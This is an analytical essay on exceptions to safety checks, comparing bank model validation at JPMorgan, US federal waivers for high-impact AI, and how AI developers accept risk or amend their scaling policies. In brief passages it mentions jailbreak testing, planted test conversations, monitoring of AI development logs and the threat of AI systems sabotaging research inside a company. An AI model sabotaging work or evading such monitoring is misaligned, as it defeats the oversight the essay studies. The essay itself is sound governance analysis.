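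The portfolio roughly tripled in the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion in net notional value, a measure of the size of the contracts. On 10 April it lost about $400 million in a day, six times the VaR figure from late January. In May JPMorgan abandoned the new model and returned to the old one. Under the old model, the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $129 million, compared with the $67 million first reported.

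It isn't clear that keeping the old model would have prevented the loss. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April, and the trading continued through them. Another of the bank's measures projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but a risk manager in the office dismissed the numbers as "garbage". People who ignored these warnings might well have ignored one more breached limit. But VaR was the figure that had reached the chief executive in January, and the new model made it look acceptable.

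Both accounts have limits as evidence, although they largely agree about the model. JPMorgan had reasons to present the affair as a series of mistakes, and the subcommittee could not interview several of the London traders. A greater problem is that the case is famous because it went badly. Other banks may have approved models with open action items, completed those items a month later and lost nothing.

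An AI developer could make the same mistake with the vaccine laboratory. If the log reviewers caught too few planted conversations, somebody could design a new test with more obvious ones, and the reviewers would pass without getting any better. To prevent this, the developer should run the old and new tests side by side and keep applying the old standard until someone independent has explained why their results differ. The 2011 guidance recommends a similar comparison before a bank replaces a model. JPMorgan should have delayed its switch when it got figures of $132 million and $66 million for the same portfolio.

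There should also have been consequences for not completing the action items. If the approval had been set to expire at, say, the end of February unless the office had automated its spreadsheets, the bank would have gone back to the higher VaR figure while the portfolio was still growing.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Banks can limit their losses from an unvalidated model by capping how much they lend with it. Suppose the bank with the small-business model starts lending before validation but caps the total at $20 million, in 1,000 loans of $20,000 each. The model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, and the bank expects to recover half of what they owe, so its expected loss is $200,000. If the true default rate is 6%, the loss is $600,000, and the bank will discover the model's error quickly because it will see about 60 defaults instead of 20. Even if nobody repays,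 the bank can't lose more than the $20 million it lent.

The vaccine laboratory's developer can limit the number of exempt users, the topics and the number of requests, but it can't limit the harm in the same way, because a single successful request might contribute to an epidemic. Not every bank has a firm cap on its losses either. As JPMorgan discovered, value at risk (VaR) describes the losses on an ordinary bad day, not the worst possible one.

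Banks also get far more feedback. If a VaR model underestimates risk by half, and daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed its estimate on about one day in five instead of one in 20. Over 60 trading days, the bank should see about 12 such days instead of 3. A bank that investigates whenever it counts seven or more will detect the fault about 98% of the time and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. So three months of data are nearly always enough to expose an error of the size seen at JPMorgan, provided that the bank records its losses honestly. JPMorgan later restated its first-quarter results because it no longer trusted the traders' valuations.

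By comparison, the developer in the earlier invented laboratory example expects one unstopped case every 250 years because it believes log review stops 80% of attempts. If review stops only 60%, it should expect one every 125 years. The developer would learn little from waiting to see which is right. Even with 50 such laboratories, the chance of a year without a case at any of them would be 82% if review stops 80% of attempts and 67% if it stops 60%. The developer might also miss a case, since a successful attacker has no reason to report it.

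| Bank practice | Use for a filter against rare misuse |
|---|---|
| Cap the money at stake | Caps on users, topics and requests help, but do not limit the harm from one success |
| Compare forecasts with outcomes | Works for wrongly blocked requests and planted tests, seldom for real attacks |
| Hold extra capital against model error | Money can pay for some damage but cannot undo an epidemic |
| Run the old and new models side by side | Works well, because both filters can screen the same requests |

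The 2011 guidance advises banks to supplement back-testing with early-warning measures when a model's outcomes take years to appear. These measures start soon after the model goes into use, but banks should not treat them as a substitute for back-testing. Planted conversations and jailbreaking contests are early-warning measures for AI filters. They can show that a filter is bad, but a good result does not prove that it would stop a patient expert.

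The guidance also treats caution as a useful response to uncertainty, but not as an excuse to leave a model unimproved. Anthropic's biology filter for Fable 5 is a fair example of both caution and later improvement, since it was very broad at launch and was narrowed afterwards.

Banks and AI developers also differ in who bears the harm from a mistake. Most of JPMorgan's trading loss fell on the bank and its shareholders, so its executives had a strong reason to want accurate models, even if some acted otherwise. AI misuse mostly harms outsiders, so an "urgent business need" is a much weaker reason for a developer to skip validation than for a bank. A public emergency, such as an outbreak of Lassa fever, would be a better reason.

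Banking practice transfers best to AI failures that are frequent and visible and do limited harm. If a developer wants to start using a customer-service agent before testing is complete, it can cap the refunds the agent may grant, count the errors each week and set a date for finishing the tests. The same approach can work when a test for dangerous abilities is unfinished, if the developer restricts the model to a small group until the results arrive and withdraws it if they are late. It cannot work if the developer publishes the model's weights, because the developer can then no longer withdraw the model.

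The 2011 guidance on models that a bank cannot validate for lack of data is the better precedent for a filter against rare and catastrophic misuse. The developer should tell whoever signs the exception that nobody has measured the filter's performance against real attackers. The developer can still face a deadline for the tests it can run, but passing them should not make a temporary exception permanent.

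## Waivers for high-impact AI in the US government

US federal agencies must also complete certain checks on high-impact AI systems, but they can waive a check through a formal procedure. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, a senior official's signature, a report to the White House and a public summary. Agencies had disclosed almost no waivers when the main deadline for the checks passed in April 2026. They may have completed the checks or found easier ways to avoid them.

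### Which systems the rule covers

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The safeguards do not apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems.

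Agencies must presume that 15 kinds of use are high-impact. These include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and deciding whom the government hires. Suppose an agency uses a model to flag benefit claims as fraudulent and withholds payment on those claims. The agency must test the model before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it for harm, train the staff who use it and provide human oversight. Claimants must be able to appeal "when appropriate", and users and the public must have a way to give feedback where appropriate.

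Someone who did not help develop the model must review the impact assessment, and an official must sign it to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. Agencies had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply, or obtain a waiver for it.

### How a waiver works

An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more practices for a specific system. The officer must first assess that system's risks in its particular setting and determine in writing that one of two grounds applies.

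The first ground is that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights. For example, an agency might have a promising model that predicts where wildfires will spread, but full testing would not finish until after the fire season. The second is that the practice would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The benefits agency could argue this if it could not pay claims on time without its fraud model.

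The memorandum does not define "unacceptable" or "critical", so a lot depends on the Chief AI Officer's judgment. This official is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency and may have a second job. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Chief AI Officer was also the chief information officer in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025).

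The Chief AI Officer may not delegate the decision to grant a waiver. They must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it and include its scope, justification and supporting evidence. They must also certify every year that the waiver is still valid and reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly. They can revoke it at any time.

Each agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and policy allow, or state that it has no waivers. For systems too sensitive to list publicly, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still requires agencies to publish how many systems have waivers and how many practices they waived for each.

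Waivers have no end date. The yearly certification works as a review date, but the memorandum has no provision for ending a waiver if the officer fails to certify it. It also does not require compensating controls as a condition of a waiver. The impact assessment should describe how the agency plans to reduce expected harms, but the Chief AI Officer can waive that assessment too.

### What changed from the 2024 rule

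The previous rule, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), came from the Biden administration's budget director. It used two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, which the 2025 memorandum merged into one. Both memoranda word the two grounds for a waiver identically and reserve the decision for the Chief AI Officer, although Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, argues that the new standard is broader and more permissive. The more important changes affect the alternatives to a waiver.

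Under the 2024 memorandum, an agency that could not comply in time could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. The agency had to explain the delay, how it was limiting the risk in the meantime, and how it would reach full compliance. The 2025 memorandum has no such extension. Agencies had a year's notice and had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, so fewer should have needed an extension.

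Still, an agency that was only partway through its tests on 3 April 2026 had no procedure for finishing late, such as the temporary exception with a deadline in the 2011 bank guidance. The agency could stop using the system, request a waiver by claiming that stopping would seriously impede its work, or take one of two routes that made a waiver unnecessary.

### Pilots and findings that a system is not high-impact

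The 2025 memorandum exempts pilot programs of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices. The Chief AI Officer must certify the pilot, and the agency must track that certification centrally. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still follow the practices "where practicable".

Agencies need this kind of exemption because they have to use a system to learn how it performs in practice. But the memorandum does not limit how many people a pilot can involve or how long it can last. The benefits agency could call its fraud model a pilot if it ran in one office for six weeks, and might try to use the same label if the model covered a whole state for two years.

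Instead of issuing a waiver, an agency can find that a system on the presumed list is not high-impact. In 2024 only the Chief AI Officer could make this finding. It required a documented risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and yearly certification, so it took about as much work as a waiver. Since 2025 any "appropriate agency official" can make it by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing.

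| | Waiver | Pilot | Finding that a system is not high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief AI Officer | Chief AI Officer | An appropriate agency official |
| What it requires | Written assessment of the system's risks | Limited scale and duration | Written documentation |
| Practices that still apply | All those not waived | Those that are practicable | None |
| When OMB learns of it | Within 30 days | No specific report | On request |
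| What the public sees | Summary and justification | No specific summary | Summary and justification |
| Later checks | Yearly, and after significant changes | None specified | The Chief AI Officer may revisit it |

(A table at the end of the memorandum also lists regular reports to OMB on these findings, which conflicts with the main text.)

A waiver may remove a single practice, while a finding that a system is not high-impact removes all of them, yet the finding now requires less evidence and a less senior official. An AI developer should not copy this arrangement. If the same executive must approve both exceptions and reclassifications, on equally good evidence, a team cannot avoid scrutiny by reclassifying a system instead of requesting an exception.

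### What counts as a principal basis

Agencies often justify these findings by arguing that the AI only supports a human decision and so is not the decision's "principal basis". A footnote in the memorandum partly supports this argument, saying that AI can be part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. But the memorandum says that a system can be high-impact even if a human oversees it.

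In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised agencies that several uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, reports that these include evaluating applicants, although hiring is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and logic behind an AI recommendation before adopting it, that review supplies the justification for the decision.

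This is reasonable if the official reviews every case. But suppose a model ranks 1,000 applicants and an official reads only the top 50 files. The official may judge those 50 independently, but the other 950 are rejected mainly because of the model's ranking. By OPM's reasoning, this system should count as high-impact.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. She would find it easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all. Her test would be harder to evade, but it could also require the full set of practices for a search tool that an official used once to find a document.

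### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had given little sign beforehand that they would use waivers. Of the 20 compliance plans that FedScoop found in autumn 2025, most described a waiver process, but none reported an approved waiver. Four agencies said they had identified no system that needed one.

After the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the replies and the changes to the agencies' public AI inventories.

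| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact systems; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | Reported all practices in place for its one high-impact system |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but listed monitoring protocols and independent review as unfinished |
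| State | Retired one high-impact system; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed systems as not high-impact; listed one waiver |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records system; had not met all requirements for its one deployed high-impact system |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply and no updated inventory |

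The Energy Department's waiver was for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Chief AI Officer had waived the tool's independent review. But the department also listed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed neither a review nor a waiver. The department may have relabelled the tool after granting the waiver, or somebody may have filled in the form incorrectly. OMB made the question about independent review multiple-choice, so the entry may just be a preset answer.

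The EPA's deployed system is a clearer test of the rule because it was in use after the deadline, the agency considered it high-impact, and it lacked some of the required practices. The EPA should have waived those practices or stopped using the system, but FedScoop reports only that the agency was still checking its systems and would take any necessary corrective action.

The relabelled Energy systems were two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory: Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, and Copilot Studio, a platform for building custom agents. An office assistant that drafts emails and summarizes documents is probably not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, so its original label may have been too cautious. The right label for Copilot Studio depends on what the laboratory's staff build with it.

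### How often agencies relabel systems

OMB later combined the inventories into one public file. According to Government Executive (2026), the file was last updated on 14 April and lists 445 high-impact uses. It puts another 110 uses in a new category for those that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not.

The proportions vary greatly by department. The figures below come from the consolidated file, Homeland Security's January inventory as reported in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), and FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*.

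| | High-impact | Presumed high-impact, then found not to be | Second group as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole government | 445 | 110 | 20% |
| Homeland Security | 51 | 46 | 47% |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | 13 | 87% |

Some of these findings may well be right. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services uses a tool to extract facts about separated families from scanned notices, so that staff can quickly see what information is missing. The department had labelled the tool safety-impacting the year before, but now argues that it does only a narrow clerical job. That is plausible, although an extraction error could still delay efforts to trace a child's parents.

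The category also misses some doubtful cases. The same department plans to have generative AI make "the first cut at scoring" essays for nursing scholarships. It did not even list this system as presumed high-impact, so the public got no explanation of why the safeguards do not apply.

### Homeland Security's late update

Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. By the deadline, a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for weeks, which may explain some of the delay.

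One of its high-impact systems was Mobile Fortify, an app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since May 2025 to compare faces and fingerprints with government records. In January, ICE had not finished the impact assessment or set up a fail-safe or an appeal process. The app was still in use around the April deadline, and the public could not tell whether the department had put these practices in place, waived them or missed the deadline.

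FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the July update filled in most of the missing information on safeguards, but that the department had also reclassified several systems so that the rule no longer applied to them. Customs and Border Protection relabelled an identity tool for travelers as not high-impact, gave no reason and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE changed a license plate tool's status back to "pilot", although it had been in operation since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which were marked "in progress".

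Other changes were easier to defend. The department said a visa database it had relabelled was only an advanced search function. ICE retired two high-impact systems, one that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond and one that screened résumés. The airport security agency labelled one of its screening tools high-impact for the first time.

That agency also marked the appeal process for its tool as "not applicable". The memorandum requires an appeal process only when appropriate, so an agency can omit it without a waiver. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's file, counts 34 high-impact systems with the same answer and only 16 with an established appeal process. Some laws rule out appeals, so not all 34 answers are attempts to evade the requirement.

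Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (October 2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

By then Homeland Security had given its Chief AI Officer a much broader power. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a directive in force since September lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance of individuals. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that the officer can grant such a waiver without telling Congress or the public and without independent review by privacy and civil rights officials, and that the waiver need never expire.

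The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the department should still have to follow OMB's procedure when it waives a minimum practice for high-impact AI. But OMB's reporting requirements may not cover the most serious exceptions, which are waivers of the department's own bans.

### Why there are so few waivers

One possible explanation is that agencies complied with the requirements, which is most plausible at Veterans Affairs. The department has nearly half of the government's high-impact systems, says it has complied, and took some systems out of use. The rule is meant to make agencies retire systems that do not meet its requirements. But compliance cannot explain the EPA's system, and NASA's inventory contradicted its spokesperson's assurance.

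The tally by AI Analytics looks much worse because, for each safeguard, about 71% of the 445 high-impact entries have no answer. But OMB requires these answers only for fully deployed systems, and many of the 445 are probably still pilots or in development. The file may also be out of date, since it shows completed testing for only 45 high-impact systems across the government, while Veterans Affairs alone says it has complied for twice that many.

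Agencies correcting wrong labels, as with the Copilot office assistant, probably also explains some of the low count. A deadline gives officials a reason to look closely at a label for the first time, so the timing of the changes is weak evidence of bad faith. The erased answers at Homeland Security are harder to explain this way, because an agency doesn't need to remove the record of its safeguards to correct a label.

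Officials may also avoid waivers because a waiver shows OMB and the public that an agency is using a high-impact system without one of the required safeguards. Running the system as a pilot or relabelling it draws much less attention and can remove more of the safeguards. However, nobody has published evidence that an official chose either route to avoid requesting a waiver.

Agencies could also have issued waivers that they did not report. Five large departments had published no update when FedScoop asked, and most of the compliance plans did not state whether any waivers existed. The low count therefore does not show that agencies rarely skip safeguards. Compliance may explain most of the low count at Veterans Affairs, while relabelling and late reporting seem more important at Homeland Security.

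Better records could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Good compliance | Dated test results and impact assessments for every deployed high-impact system, completed before 3 April |
| Correct relabelling | Independent reviewers who have not seen the agency's label also conclude that the system is not high-impact |
| Avoidance | Systems that kept the same users and purpose after relabelling or a move to "pilot", especially after someone had drafted a waiver request |
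| Missing reports | Waivers in OMB's files that do not appear on agency websites |

OMB could check for missing reports within days by comparing the waiver forms it has received with what agencies have published. It could also have reviewers examine all 110 relabelled systems. The reviewers would need access to the systems themselves, since the published justifications can be as short as two sentences.

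In disputed cases, an agency could measure how much the AI affects decisions. It could give the same 200 past benefit claims to two groups of officials and show the model's fraud flags to only one group. If the officials who see the flags reject 60% of the flagged claims and the others reject 20% of them, it would be hard to argue that the model merely supports a human decision.

Each system needs a permanent identifier to be tracked over time, because agencies change systems' names and descriptions. Agencies are supposed to keep such identifiers, but FedScoop reports that some do not. OMB would also need usage logs from the months after the deadline, since an inventory can list a system as retired or in pilot while staff use it as before.

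## How AI developers accept risk or change their own safety rules

Federal agencies must follow a White House procedure to skip a check on high-impact AI, but AI developers mostly write their own safety rules. If a promised safeguard is missing when a model is ready, the developer can delay the model, accept the risk and go ahead, or change the promise.

### Who accepts the risk at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months. The company's experts describe what its models can do and which safeguards are in place, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or deploy.

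These two executives tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about their decision afterwards, but neither body has to approve an ordinary decision in advance. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and, according to Anthropic, can over time appoint a majority of the board.

In the policy, Anthropic promises to keep its protections against known types of biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025. For more advanced risks, the executives mostly have to judge an argument. Anthropic says fixed lists of future safeguards proved too rigid.

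One such judgment concerned Model 2, which Anthropic was using internally in the summer of 2026 and had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company rated the risk as low but was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. A test that can't detect improvement is a weakened safeguard, even if nobody disabled it.

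The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, reviews major contracts and receives reports of policy violations. An officer who has approved a release under a generous reading of the rules is badly placed to investigate a complaint about that reading. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must receive it.

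Much less is public about individual exceptions. Anthropic's policy on reporting noncompliance refers exception requests to an internal form and gives no criteria for granting them. In early 2026, Anthropic expanded the reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations. Outsiders still can't tell whether the form has fields for an end date or a compensating control.

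### The duty to report deviations

Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in its risk reports, or to track and report noteworthy changes, including temporary ones, usually in the next report. The eleven-month gap in the biology filter became public in such a report.

Anthropic can fulfil this promise by reporting a deviation afterwards, so the promise does not require prior approval. The company also says it should make a strong attempt to prevent ongoing changes from significantly increasing risk. It leaves temporary changes out of that sentence and does not define "temporary".

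Readers may also learn of a deviation late. Suppose a report published on 31 January describes the situation on 1 January. If Anthropic lifts a safeguard on 2 January, that report won't cover it, and the next one may not come out until the end of July. By then the safeguard may be back, and nobody outside the company could have objected while it was off.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could find that an executive never approved a report, but would not judge whether an approval was wise. The review could be more useful for checking exceptions if the reviewer compared the deviations Anthropic has published with those in its internal records.

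Anthropic's employees may notice problems sooner. At least 200 of them receive each risk report in full, and other staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted version. Each quarter, the board hears about reports of possible noncompliance. If Anthropic confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

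In November 2026, Anthropic reached a threshold for AI that automates AI research, for which it had promised new safeguards. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said it planned to complete several measures by the time its models reached the threshold. It would pursue unconventional security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, and systematically assess its models' alignment. Its own testers would also have to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programs. The blogger thezvi judged at the time that Anthropic was not close to finishing all of them.

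On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter post with a bot as co-author, quotes the filing. Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

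Anthropic does not appear to have announced that the promised measures were complete. If any were unfinished, a conventional exception would list them, restrict the use of new models until they were done and set a deadline. Version 3.4 does not require such a document. It describes the goals in Anthropic's published safety roadmap as targets against which the company will grade itself, "not hard commitments", so missing one would not be a breach.

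Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December, so it had not issued a new version to announce the pause. The policy already allowed it to pause in circumstances its formal commitments do not cover.

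Pausing general release was a costly and cautious decision, but it does not by itself limit how Anthropic uses new models internally. The threshold concerns automated research, much of which happens inside the company. The pause can therefore substitute for unfinished safeguards only if Anthropic also restricts internal use.

It is also unclear when Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the 2 required. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic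 had not crossed the threshold by then.

That difference is small in the policy's own example, where AI training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain, while a factor of 1.97 would give a gain of about 76-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart, so the finding depends heavily on who makes it.

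### When rivals have weaker safeguards

A developer may argue that its model adds little danger because people can already get similar help from a rival's less protected model. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. If the industry-wide risk is high and the argument plays even a partial role, Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to warn the public.

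Who has to approve therefore depends on whether the role is partial or major. The policy doesn't define either term, and the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so the two executives can influence whether they need anyone else's consent.

Marginal risk can also mislead when several developers rely on it. In a hypothetical example, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1% a year when all five leading developers use strong filters. An attacker needs only one unprotected model, so the chance rises to 1% as soon as one developer drops its filter. The other four can then drop theirs and truthfully report that they have added almost no risk. No developer could then reduce the risk by restoring only its own filter, so all five can call their marginal risk negligible, although together they have made an attack ten times as likely.

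Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk that already exists. The argument can also be correct. If a rival's model already gives attackers everything they need, a strict filter may mainly block legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safety requirements in an area where another developer has released a model with dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

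Like a good exception, the clause has a specific trigger, a public record and a minimum level of protection. But it sets no end date, and OpenAI would not have to restore its safeguards if the rival later improved. The minimum could also be very low if it is tied to a careless rival.

Anthropic's formal commitments about competitors work in the opposite direction, requiring it to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither commitment applies in a close race with one careless rival, which may well be the most likely situation. In that case, Anthropic promises only to strongly consider a pause.

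Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that how far it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If existing tools already made the outcome possible, the model might not cross the threshold, so, as with reclassification, nobody would need to accept a risk.

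The table compares the four companies, using the versions mentioned above and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. The last three may have changed since.

| Developer | Who decides | Main evidence | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and Trust | Risk report and internal criticism of it | Redacted risk report every three to six months |
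| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | Reports on the model's abilities and its safeguards | Test results and reasoning for major releases |
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body | A written case that the model is safe enough, for each critical ability it has reached | The framework and reports on individual models |
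| Meta | A leadership team | Threat scenarios and an assessment of residual risk | Model cards and research papers |

None of these frameworks appears to set out a public procedure for individual exceptions, with a named signer and an end date for each. Developers mostly use them to assess whether the whole model is safe enough, so a missing safeguard is one consideration among many.

A strict rule can still slow a release. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was delaying its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. "Critical" is the higher of two levels in OpenAI's April 2025 framework and requires safeguards during development as well as before release, so delaying the release would not be enough if Astra reached that level. OpenAI has since released Astra.

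### Changing the rule instead

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list what changed. Unlike an ordinary decision to accept risk, an amendment needs the board's approval, but once approved it can apply to every later model.

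An early case shows the difference between an amendment and an exception. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra time had improved the tests. An exception could have covered those three days and then ended. Anthropic instead amended the policy to extend the interval to six months, far more than the delay required. It argued that the shorter interval led to rushed work, and six months may be the better rule.

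Anthropic found four shortfalls in that review and judged that all of them posed minimal risk. In three cases it responded partly by changing the policy's wording. It concluded, among other things, that its rules needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better.

The amendment of 14 May 2025 was more controversial. It narrowed the range of insiders covered by Anthropic's standard for protecting model weights, eight days before Anthropic first put the standard into effect with the release of Claude Opus 4.

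Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The biological threat it was guarding against involves many people using an unfiltered model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause that. Few employees could steal a model, so it believed these employees did not change the risk much. The danger it associated with automated research was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally does not depend on stolen weights.

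This reasoning is plausible for that one standard, but it doesn't fully account for how bad a theft would be, because Anthropic can repair its filter after a jailbreak but can't take back a stolen model. Critics also objected to the timing. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that a company should not lower a requirement at the last minute to meet it.

A temporary exception would have handled the timing better than an immediate amendment. Anthropic could have kept the old wording, stated which protections against insiders were not ready, and launched Claude Opus 4 under a signed exception lasting, say, six months. Meanwhile, the board could have considered the amendment separately. If the reasoning for the amendment was sound, the company would have lost little by waiting to adopt it.

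The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, went much further. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not.

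| If a required safeguard is missing | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Do not train or deploy | Assess the overall risk |
| To go ahead | Amend the policy or break it | Approve a risk report that justifies the decision |
| Main question | Do the safeguards meet the standard? | Do the benefits justify the remaining risk? |

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so critics can reasonably reply that it gave up an untested commitment. But a company that thinks a rule will fail should change it early, because a change made days before a launch will look self-serving.

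In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the rewrite among his criticisms of Anthropic, saying it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a later post on the thezvi blog, reproduces Amodei's reply. Amodei said the change was necessary for flexibility and argued that a responsible company influences its rivals more if it is at the frontier. He also listed safety measures that had lost Anthropic business, such as its strict biology filters.

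Those sacrifices, and the pause Anthropic announced a month later, are evidence that it sometimes puts safety first. But a commitment is most useful when the company no longer wants to keep it. Outsiders could once check whether Anthropic had kept a promise, but now they have to assess whether its executives made a good decision.

Not all of the later amendments loosened the rules. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. On 8 July Anthropic added a requirement that it disclose redactions, but ended the requirement to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance, citing the need to keep sensitive information within a smaller group.

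On the same day, Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research, one week before the date assessed in its August report. Under the new wording, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. Four months later, the company declared the threshold met under the revised definition, which weighs against the suspicion that the timing invites.

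thezvi expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find some other way around it. The blogger accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event.

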